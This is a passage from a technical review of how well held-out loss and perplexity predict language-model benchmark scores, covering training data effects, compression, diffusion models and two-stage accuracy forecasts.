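E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values that the held-out loss and the benchmark loss can reach with the given training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first estimated E₁ and E₂ from how each loss falls as computing power increases, then fitted K and κ. If κ is 1, halving the gap between the held-out loss and its minimum also halves the gap for the benchmark loss. If κ is 0.5, the benchmark gap shrinks by only 29%. The law fitted nearly all the setups well, but it was less accurate for models with a high loss, which were mostly early in training.

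| What changed | Versions compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (general web pages), the Pile (a mixture of sources) | Large |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT, which are transformers, and Mamba, a state-space model | Slight |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
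| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay | Negligible |

The small effect of architecture is surprising because a transformer can access every earlier token in its context, while Mamba carries forward only a fixed-size summary. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual Llama and Mamba models, with about 420 million parameters each, after about 8 billion tokens of training. In the table, held-out loss is averaged over five corpora and answer loss over five benchmarks, two of which have their own columns.

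| Training data | Model | Held-out loss | Answer loss | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same held-out loss, but their answer losses differ by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest held-out loss but predict the answers much worse than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Most of the difference comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, which educational web pages probably resemble. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, C4 has a slight advantage.

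The architectures match only approximately. With FineWeb-Edu, Llama has the lower held-out loss, but Mamba has the lower answer loss. This gap of 0.16 is small compared with the effect of the data.

The power law can also fit the answer loss well when a model cannot answer the questions. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as it did on other benchmarks. The results cover only conventional training, and some less common methods, such as adding layers gradually during training, change the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

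### Repeated and paraphrased training data

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested two ways of training for longer when fresh text runs out. They either repeated the corpus, up to 64 times in total, or added paraphrases by a small language model, which rewrote documents as questions, tables, FAQs and similar formats. The models they trained had 14 to 600 million parameters. When they plotted average benchmark results against held-out loss, the repeated and paraphrased runs fell on a single curve. They concluded that held-out loss predicts benchmark results regardless of the training setting.

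That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Both methods started from samples of the same corpus, Dolma-3, so the experiment did not include the kind of change that moved the curve most for Mayilvahanan and colleagues. It does show that a developer can repeat or reword a corpus extensively without moving the curve much. This result was not certain in advance, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had seen a slight shift when duplicates were absent from the Pile. The results may differ because removing duplicates changes the proportions of a corpus, while repeating all of it does not.

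### How often the curve is predictable

A curve relating held-out loss to benchmark score can exist and still be of little use for forecasting. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed Gadre and colleagues' published results for 46 tasks and sorted the tasks by how the score changed as held-out loss fell.

| Pattern | Change in the score as held-out loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves smoothly, in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss |
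| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction, for example by improving and then getting worse |
| Noisy | Improves overall, but with large scatter |
| Trendless | Shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | Stays almost flat, then rises steeply along an S-shaped curve |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The remaining 28 fell into the other five patterns and included tasks from well-known benchmarks.

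The 39% figure counts only the tasks on which a simple formula fitted well. Scores also improve with lower loss on tasks with a breakthrough, and usually on noisy ones. However, the scores of small models on the flat part of a breakthrough curve can't be used to predict when the rise will come. Inverse scaling is a more serious problem for anyone who uses loss to choose a model, because the model with the lower loss does worse on the task.

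Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up their tests. Lourie and colleagues compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of DataDecide, a project that had evaluated its own models on ten of the same tasks. Three tasks behaved differently in the two sets. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the results of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in DataDecide. The two projects had used different prompts and different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, looked trendless in DataDecide only because its models' losses were too close together; the trend was visible in the wider range of models that Gadre and colleagues had trained. MMLU scores improved in both sets, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

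The share of predictable tasks would therefore probably differ with other models or another evaluation program. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one.

### Choosing the validation corpus

Losses on different texts are not comparable, so researchers need a common validation corpus (held-out text for measuring loss) to compare models trained on different corpora. There is no obvious choice of corpus, and the choice can change the conclusion.

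Lourie and colleagues showed this with models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large collection. They measured the models' loss on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages from the Paloma benchmark. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, both groups of models fell on the same curve. When they used loss on the code instead, the curves separated, and the models trained on C4 scored much higher at a given loss.

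The likely reason is that RedPajama contains program code, while the makers of C4 filtered most code out. Suppose a model trained on C4 and one trained on RedPajama both score 50% on HellaSwag and both have a loss of 3.0 on C4, so their points coincide on the first plot. On code, the loss might be 2.5 for the first model and 1.5 for the second. On the second plot, the C4 model then reaches 50% at a much higher loss, which makes C4 look like the better training data for HellaSwag even though the two models score the same.

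On CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage, the models trained on RedPajama did better than those trained on C4 when both had the same loss on C4, but worse when both had the same loss on code.

These plots are therefore a poor way to choose training data. They show how high a model scores at a given loss, so a corpus can look good just because models trained on it predict the validation text badly. Comparing the scores of models trained with the same amount of computation avoids this problem. The example also qualifies the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who used FineWeb-Edu as the validation corpus in their main plots and report that this choice did not affect their findings. Their finding that training data shifts the curve probably does not depend on the validation corpus, but the ranking of training corpora may.

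### Equal loss on the same training data

A year later, Lourie relied on loss much more in a paper with other colleagues. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose choosing between model designs by training hundreds of very small models. The method depends on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, the claim that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if their loss is equal.

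They took this assumption from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and checked it against accuracy, which the earlier study had not used as its measure. All their models trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the main experiments covered sizes from 4 to 268 million parameters. They randomly chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and in some experiments the number of layers. On each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models fell along a single curve, though sometimes a noisy one. The curves differed greatly between benchmarks, and some changed direction.

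The two papers by Lourie and colleagues are compatible because they test different claims. The 2025 paper is mainly about whether researchers can fit the curve on small models and extend it to large ones, which they often can't. The 2026 paper relies only on the weaker claim that two models with the same training data lie on the same curve, whatever its shape. Both papers find that this no longer holds when the training data changes.

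What a developer can conclude from loss therefore depends on the decision:

- To choose between two architectures for the same training data, the developer can prefer the one that reaches a given loss with less computing power. It should reach the corresponding benchmark scores more cheaply too. This holds even if the curve changes direction, because the developer can stop training at whichever loss gives the best score.
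- To choose between two training corpora, loss is not enough, since each corpus has its own curve.
- To forecast the score of a larger model, the developer needs to know the shape of the curve, and on many tasks small models do not reveal it.

Lourie and colleagues used the method to test whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, should come before or after the main operations in each block, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They first confirmed that both designs followed the same trend on several benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, and then compared the designs by loss alone. Putting the layers before the operations gave lower loss for the same computing power over the sizes they tested and made the models easier to tune, which agrees with current practice.

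Their evidence is weaker for difficult benchmarks. Very small models mostly guess on these, so their scores would fall on the same flat line even if their designs would perform differently at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues therefore say the check requires tasks on which small models already show some ability.

### Multiple-choice tests and generated answers

Most of the evidence that equal loss means equal scores comes from multiple-choice tests. An evaluation program can score these tests without having the model write anything, by computing the probability the model gives each listed answer and checking whether the right answer has the highest one. Held-out loss is a similar measure because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to existing text.

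In a generation task, the model must produce the answer itself, and one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. It solves 12% of the problems at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Modest improvements in prediction can therefore produce a steep rise in the score, much like the breakthrough pattern. The score also depends on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, as the changes to Meena showed.

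The studies of held-out loss contain much less evidence about tasks of this kind. Qin and colleagues trained models that were too small to do much better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, so they used the loss on the reference answers instead of accuracy. The single curve they found for these tasks therefore shows how well the models predict a given solution. Their accuracy results did include LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, and SQuAD, which has short answers to questions about a text. Neither task lists answer options, but the main result averages them with three multiple-choice tests. On CoQA, which also has short answers, the relation between performance and loss depended on both the training data and the validation corpus.

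Meena's replies were longer and unconstrained, and perplexity predicted their ratings very well. But the raters judged whether a reply made sense in a casual conversation, which is much easier to achieve than a correct proof or a working program. These studies do not establish that two models with the same training data and held-out loss will be equally accurate on long answers that must be correct.

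## Models with equal or lower loss that perform worse

Models with equal loss can differ clearly in ability, and sometimes the model with the lower loss does worse. Such cases help to identify what else matters, provided the difference in scores is too large to be chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.4 points on 1,319, the size of the GSM8K test set. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 times as large, and a difference of less than two standard errors may well be due to chance. These standard errors account only for the choice of questions, but retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its score.

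### Equal loss with different internal representations

Earlier researchers had found architectures with the same loss but different task results. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed that this can also happen within a single architecture (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022). They trained models to fill in a masked word in artificial text. Because they had designed the source of the text, they knew the lowest possible loss and could train models until their loss was close to it.

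Ability was usually measured by freezing the model and training a simple linear classifier on its internal representations, the numbers a network computes for each token. In one experiment, a random grammar generated the sentences, and the classifier had to identify the grammatical category at a certain position in the sentence's structure.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 3.204 | 89.9% ± 0.3 | 49.2% ± 0.8 |
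| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% ± 0.6 | 42.3% ± 1.5 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model that transfers badly was trained with an extra objective that made its representations less useful for other tasks while keeping the loss low. The lookup table, a hypothetical model whose representations are the true word probabilities, has the lowest possible loss and the worst scores. The two trained models differ by almost 7 points on each task, several times the reported spread. Where Liu and colleagues explain this spread, they attribute it to retraining the classifier, so it may not include variation between pretraining runs.

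Ordinary training choices also changed performance with little change in loss. Larger models outperformed smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points on three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

Liu and colleagues explain these results by flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives and is lower for flatter minima. The trace was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the one trained to transfer badly. Because text is unpredictable, training on individual examples keeps changing the parameters in different directions even when the average loss can't fall any further. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, these changes gradually move the model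 towards flatter minima with the same loss.

A toy language of brackets shows how flatness could help. Every sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must fill in a missing one. It can count the brackets or combine many random features that together give the right answer. Both solutions have zero loss, but counting is flatter and also works on strings with unequal numbers of brackets.

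This evidence is about tasks that require further training. Two models that gave the same probabilities to every text would write the same answers to a prompt, even if their internal representations differed. But real language models are far from the lowest possible loss, so two of them can have the same average loss and still give different probabilities to the same text.

### The Nexus optimizer

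Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, looked for a similar effect in language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and training lowers their average loss. The parameters that minimise the average can be close to the best parameters for each source or far from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model does better on new tasks if they are close. In a simplified case where every source's loss is a quadratic function with the same curvature a,

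expected loss on a new task = training loss + (a / K) × σ²

where K is the number of sources and σ² measures how widely their best parameters are spread. The formula assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources.

Finding the best parameters for every source would take far too much computation. Nexus instead encourages the gradients of different sources to point the same way, so that a training step on one source also helps with the others:

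1. The program copies the model.
2. It updates the copy on several batches of text in turn, with steps of a fixed size γ.
3. It passes the total change to an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, which treats it as the gradient and updates the original model.
4. It makes a new copy and repeats the process.

Standard training computes the gradients of all these batches at the same parameters. Nexus computes each one after the previous batches have already moved the copy. On average, and up to an approximation error, this has the effect of minimising

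γ × Σ Lᵢ − γ² × (K − 1)/(4K) × Σ cos(∇Lᵢ, ∇Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on source i, and the cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction. Consecutive batches usually come from different sources, so the practical version doesn't need to sort them. It added 2.5% to the training time of the 3-billion-parameter model.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for AdamW alone and the second is for AdamW with Nexus. The average covers eight benchmarks.

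| Setting (3 billion parameters) | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting, 10% mathematics | 1.606 / 1.602 | 44 / 59 | 37.1 / 40.3 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1.591 / 1.588 | 54 / 62 | 38.0 / 41.7 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 60 / 59 | 41.0 / 43.4 |
| 40% mathematics | 1.336 / 1.339 | 64 / 70 | 40.6 / 44.4 |
| 70% mathematics | 1.033 / 1.040 | 77 / 76 | 41.7 / 44.1 |
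| Public training data | 1.330 / 1.338 | 44 / 47 | 39.0 / 41.2 |

The most striking result, a 15-point gain on GSM8K in the main setting, disappeared with the cosine schedule and with 70% mathematics. The GSM8K scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 questions. A 15-point difference would then be about two standard errors. The gain in the main setting is probably more than luck, because the Nexus model also solved over 95% of the questions that the AdamW model solved, whereas random differences would go both ways.

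The average accuracy, which rose by 2 to 4 points in all six settings, is better evidence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained each model twice in the main setting. The average gain there was 2.9 points, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.3. A real gain of a few points still seems likely, although two runs are few and AdamW was ahead by 1.5 points at one intermediate checkpoint from another experiment.

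The reason for the gain is less clear. In the main setting, the similarity between the gradients of the training data and GSM8K fell slightly, from 0.037 to 0.033, even though GSM8K improved the most. Nexus also led to flatter minima. After 50,000 training steps, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 1.6 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with Nexus and 8.3 for one trained with AdamW alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from flatness, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

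Muon, a newer optimizer that orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix, showed no such advantage at equal loss. It reached a loss of 1.577 and an average accuracy of 39.4%, both better than AdamW's. But when Chen, Zhang and colleagues plotted loss on the benchmarks against pretraining loss, the checkpoints of the two optimizers fell on almost the same curve. Muon's gain seems to come from its lower pretraining loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues likewise found that ordinary optimizer settings hardly change this curve. Nexus differs because it adds a second objective to training.

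A developer can therefore use loss to compare Muon with AdamW, but not with Nexus. The Nexus model's loss was 0.025 higher than Muon's, which would suggest that it was clearly worse, but its average accuracy was 0.9 points higher. That difference in accuracy is too small to show that Nexus is better.

### Compressed models

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Most methods use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to change the weights. Developers often check the result by measuring perplexity on generic text.

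Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, tested this check on financial tasks. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways, calibrating on WikiText when a method needed calibration, and measured perplexity on other text from WikiText.

| Version | Method | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No compression | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
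| SmoothQuant | Rescales, then rounds weights and activations to 8 bits | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | Rounds weights to 4 bits and adjusts others to offset the errors | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | Rescales the most important weights to protect them, then rounds to 4 bits | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | Simply rounds weights to 4 bits | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | Removes half the weights and adjusts the rest | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
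| Wanda | Removes the half with the smallest product of weight and typical input | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity correctly ranks the six compressed models on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. On numerical questions, which mostly required calculations from financial reports, it ranks GPTQ incorrectly. GPTQ has a lower perplexity than AWQ but scores 3.8 points lower.

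That difference is about four standard errors, since the numerical tests had more than 5,000 questions in total. Most of it comes from one test, FinQA, on which GPTQ scored 36.9% and AWQ 45.8%. It also depends on the calibration data. When Ye and colleagues calibrated with financial-task examples instead of WikiText, GPTQ's average rose by 3.0 points and AWQ's fell by 1.0, leaving both at about 60%. GPTQ's 0.4-point deficit against RTN is within noise. So is its 0.6-point lead over AWQ in classification, so the perfect ranking there is partly luck.

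The uneven damage from pruning is much larger than any of these differences. Pruning with Wanda lowered the model's scores by 19 points in classification and 41 on numerical questions. When Ye and colleagues applied SparseGPT to another model, Qwen3-8B, the scores fell by 3.5 and 21.5 points. A single perplexity value cannot show which ability has declined.

The two kinds of task also differ in how the model answers. Ye and colleagues scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels. For numerical questions, the model wrote out its reasoning, so a small error at any step could make the final answer wrong. The original models hit the 2,048-token limit in fewer than 4% of answers, but the worst pruned model hit it in about 45%, usually because it was repeating itself or had strayed from the question.

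Ye and colleagues also summarise two studies from 2024. Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruning can leave perplexity almost unchanged while seriously harming performance on tasks that require knowledge. Peiyu Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning mostly survives quantization to 4 bits but deteriorates sharply at 2 bits.

### Different types of diffusion model

Diffusion language models, such as SEDD, refine a whole passage in steps. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared three types with an ordinary left-to-right model:

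- MDLM starts with every token masked and reveals them in steps. It can't change a token once it has revealed it.
- Duo starts from random tokens and can revise each of them several times.
- Eso-LM also reveals masked tokens, but each prediction uses only the tokens it has already revealed, which lets the program reuse earlier computations.

Researchers used small models to estimate how much more computation each type of model needs to match the left-to-right model's loss. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each type on 2.1 trillion tokens. For GSM8K, they fine-tuned the models on similar problems and had all of them generate answers from left to right, one token at a time.

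| Model | Computation needed for equal loss | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1× | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| MDLM | 14× | 50.5% | 58.8% |
| Duo | 23× | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Eso-LM | 32× | 46.0% | 33.4% |

Duo scored highest on GSM8K despite its poor loss. It led MDLM by 7.0 points, or 3.7 standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. It led the left-to-right model by 2.9 points, which is only 1.6 standard errors, and scored lower than that model on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, by 19 points on ARC-Easy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one type of diffusion model can have lower loss than another and still perform worse, but weak evidence that Duo is better at mathematics than a left-to-right model. It also included only one pretrained model of each type.

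*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a weaker version of this pattern. Benchmark results followed the loss overall, but models that start from random tokens did slightly better on reasoning tasks, including GSM8K, and masked models did slightly better on tasks that depend on knowledge.

Losses are not strictly comparable between left-to-right and diffusion models. A left-to-right model can produce a given text in only one way, so researchers can compute the text's probability exactly. A diffusion model can produce the same text in an enormous number of ways, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them, so researchers calculate an upper bound on the loss instead.

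Suppose a masked model can produce a short text in two equally likely orders, with a probability of 0.5 in one order and 0.02 in the other. The text's true probability is the average, 0.26, which gives a loss of 1.35 nats for the whole text. The bound averages the two logarithms instead and gives 2.30 nats. If the probability were 0.26 in both orders, the bound would equal the true loss. The error in the bound thus depends on how much the probability varies between the possible ways of producing the text, and these ways differ between a model that reveals masked tokens and one that revises random tokens. The type with the lower bound could therefore have the higher true loss. For example, if the bounds are 3.0 and 3.1 nats per token, the true losses could be 2.95 and 2.9.

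*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bound for masked models. Large masked models usually choose the next position by a fixed rule, such as revealing the token they are most confident about. Such a rule allows only one order for any text, so the sum has a single term. The method replays the generation, reveals the true token at each step and adds up the log-probabilities.

On the One Billion Word corpus, the method of Turok and colleagues reduced MDLM's perplexity from a bound of 31.8 to 29.0, and SEDD's from 32.7 to 31.5. The difference between the two grew from 0.9 to 2.5, so the bound can be misleading even when both are masked models. Some of the improvement comes from the order itself, because the same network assigns different probabilities to texts under a different ordering rule. In a scaling comparison, the amount masked models need to match a left-to-right model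 fell from 16 times that model's computation to 9 times. The method doesn't apply to models like Duo, so it can't show whether Duo's true loss is higher than MDLM's.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within a type of diffusion model but can mislead across types.

### Factual accuracy

An older example comes from *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark called FACTOR. Each item consists of the beginning of a document, the sentence that comes next, and three false versions of that sentence. For example, a false version might change the year a judge took office from 1985 to 1987. A model is correct if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote the false versions, and a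 manual check found that about 98% of them were false.

On the Wikipedia version of the benchmark, accuracy and perplexity were highly correlated across models. Muhlgay and colleagues point out two exceptions.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |

With 2,994 items, the 4.2-point difference between GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B is more than three standard errors. The 0.3-point difference between the smaller models is within noise, but it is still surprising that OPT-2.7B did as well as GPT-Neo-2.7B despite having a clearly higher perplexity.

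In both pairs, the OPT model is more accurate than its perplexity suggests. Training data probably accounts for some of this, since it differs between the two families and can shift the relation between loss and benchmark scores. Size may also matter, because OPT-66B has 11 times as many parameters as GPT-J-6B, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

Muhlgay and colleagues also tested whether the difference appeared in text the models wrote themselves. They had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B continue Wikipedia passages cut off just before a particular fact, and judged whether the continuation got the fact right. Among the continuations that mentioned the fact, 24.8% were correct for GPT-J-6B and 38.8% for OPT-66B. The percentages come from only about 230 continuations per model, with up to three from the same passage, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with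 FACTOR and not with perplexity.

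## Loss on a reference answer as a substitute for accuracy

Held-out loss averages over text that is mostly unrelated to a given task. Researchers can get a measure closer to the task by computing loss on a benchmark's correct answers. They usually report this reference-answer loss in bits per byte of the answer.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a HellaSwag question that describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, followed by four possible continuations. The program appends the correct continuation, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again", to the description and measures the model's loss on those words, without listing the four options in the prompt.

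### Progress that accuracy misses

Accuracy can't distinguish between models that almost always fail. If one model solves each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems once in 100,000 attempts, and another solves each once in 10,000, both will most likely score zero. But if every problem has only one acceptable answer, the second model's loss is lower by 2.3 nats per answer. On multiple-choice tests, the right answer's probability can keep rising while a wrong answer remains more probable, as often happened with the Mamba models on ARC-Challenge.

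Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared bits per byte with the usual scores on 30 benchmarks. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the spread of scores between models divided by the variation between the last few checkpoints of a training run. They also tested whether 25 training corpora ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models, and used small models to forecast the result of a 13-billion-parameter model. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the usual score and the second for bits per byte.

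| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs of corpora ranked correctly | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 / 88.6 | 51% / 90% | 11.9% / 1.9% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 / 7.0 | 46% / 77% | 38.6% / 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 / 41.8 | 68% / 95% | 23.6% / 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 / 14.9 | 74% / 95% | 1.4% / 1.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 / 64.6 | 93% / 93% | 5.3% / 0.8% |
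| SQuAD | 23.8 / 29.0 | 60% / 62% | 7.6% / 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 / 22.6 | 82% / 83% | 3.5% / 18.6% |

Bits per byte improved the ranking on 90% of the benchmarks and the forecast on 73%. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where small models rarely succeed.

Heineman and colleagues define a correct ranking as one in which small and large models agree on the same measure. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that the small models' bits per byte usually predict which large model will have fewer bits per byte, not which one will solve more problems. DataDecide, the project that trained these models, provides more direct evidence about accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that DataDecide found likelihood-based measures could predict the accuracy ranking of the 1-billion-parameter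 models with 0.01% of the computing power needed to train them.

### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how an evaluation program turns the loss on a multiple-choice answer into accuracy:

1. It computes the log-probability of the right answer.
2. It exponentiates this to get the answer's probability.
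3. It divides that by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. It counts the question as correct if no other option has a larger share.

For five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely these quantities followed training compute on each question. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Exponentiating did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step weakened the relationship further.

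The damage comes from the wrong options, which the loss ignores. The following example has four options and a right answer 20 bytes long.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Bits per byte | Share of right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 25% | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 25% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 50% | Right |

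The medium model gives the right answer twice as much probability as the small one does, but it still ranks a wrong option higher because that option's probability has grown even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with computing power. A better model presumably learns what an answer to such a question looks like, and so gives every plausible option more probability. But models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong ones.

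*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* splits the loss into a format term and a decision term. The format term is the loss on giving any of the listed options instead of some other text, and the decision term is the loss on choosing the right one among them. In the example, the small model has a loss of 8 bits for format and 2 for decision, the medium model 7 and 2, and the large model 7 and 1. Accuracy depends only on the probabilities behind the decision term, so the medium model's improvement over the small one, which is entirely in format, does not affect it.

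The paper measured both terms on four benchmarks in 49 models from two collections in which the tokenizer varied, scoring either the text of the answers or just their letters. In all sixteen combinations of collection, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte than the decision term. This suggests that answer loss is a poor basis for choosing a tokenizer. This result may not apply to comparisons between small and large models, whose ability to choose the right answer differs much more.

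According to Schaeffer and colleagues, averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the result on one question without an opposite change elsewhere. The Brier score, a smoother alternative to accuracy, doesn't solve it either. It adds up the squared errors in the options' shares of the probability, so it also depends on how probability is split among the wrong options.

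The example also shows how scores can jump. The loss falls by one bit at each step, but the result changes only once, from wrong to right. If many questions change at about the same model size, the benchmark score rises steeply even though the loss has been falling steadily. Answer loss can therefore reveal progress before a jump, but it doesn't predict when the jump will come, because that also depends on the wrong options.

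### Two-stage forecasts

Meta used answer loss to forecast the accuracy of Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers from the computing power used in training, and then converted this loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, extended the method to eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their first stage is the usual scaling law in the number of parameters and training tokens, fitted to the answer loss L instead of the held-out loss. The second is

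accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k × (L − L₀))) + b

For example, if a = −0.75, b = 1, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.6, the predicted accuracy is 29% at a loss of 0.9 bits per byte, 63% at 0.6 and 96% at 0.3. An error in the first stage changes the predicted accuracy most where the curve is steep. Overestimating a loss of 0.6 by 10% lowers the predicted accuracy by 11 percentage points, while the same relative error at 0.9 lowers it by 2.

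Bhagia and colleagues fitted both stages to a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computation used to train the two larger models. The predictions were off by about 4 points on average, but by less than 2 points for both models on MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and Social IQa.

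The forecasts were worse for the two ARC benchmarks. For the larger model, the first stage overestimated the answer loss by 9% on ARC-Challenge and 16% on ARC-Easy, and the predicted accuracies had relative errors of 18% and 11%. Held-out loss on C4 worked much better as the intermediate quantity for these benchmarks, cutting the smaller model's relative error on ARC-Challenge from 17% to 1%, but it was less accurate than answer loss on MMLU and HellaSwag. Using a loss that also took the wrong answers into account raised the error on MMLU from about 1% to about 20%, although it seems a natural remedy for the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified.

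Researchers at Apple questioned whether the intermediate step helps at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from computing power C:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. They report an average relative error of 2.0% for this direct method and 6.4% to 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the difference to first-stage errors that the second stage amplifies. The 2.0% somewhat understates the direct method's error, because the individual results they list for twelve benchmarks average 4.7%, with errors of 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems.

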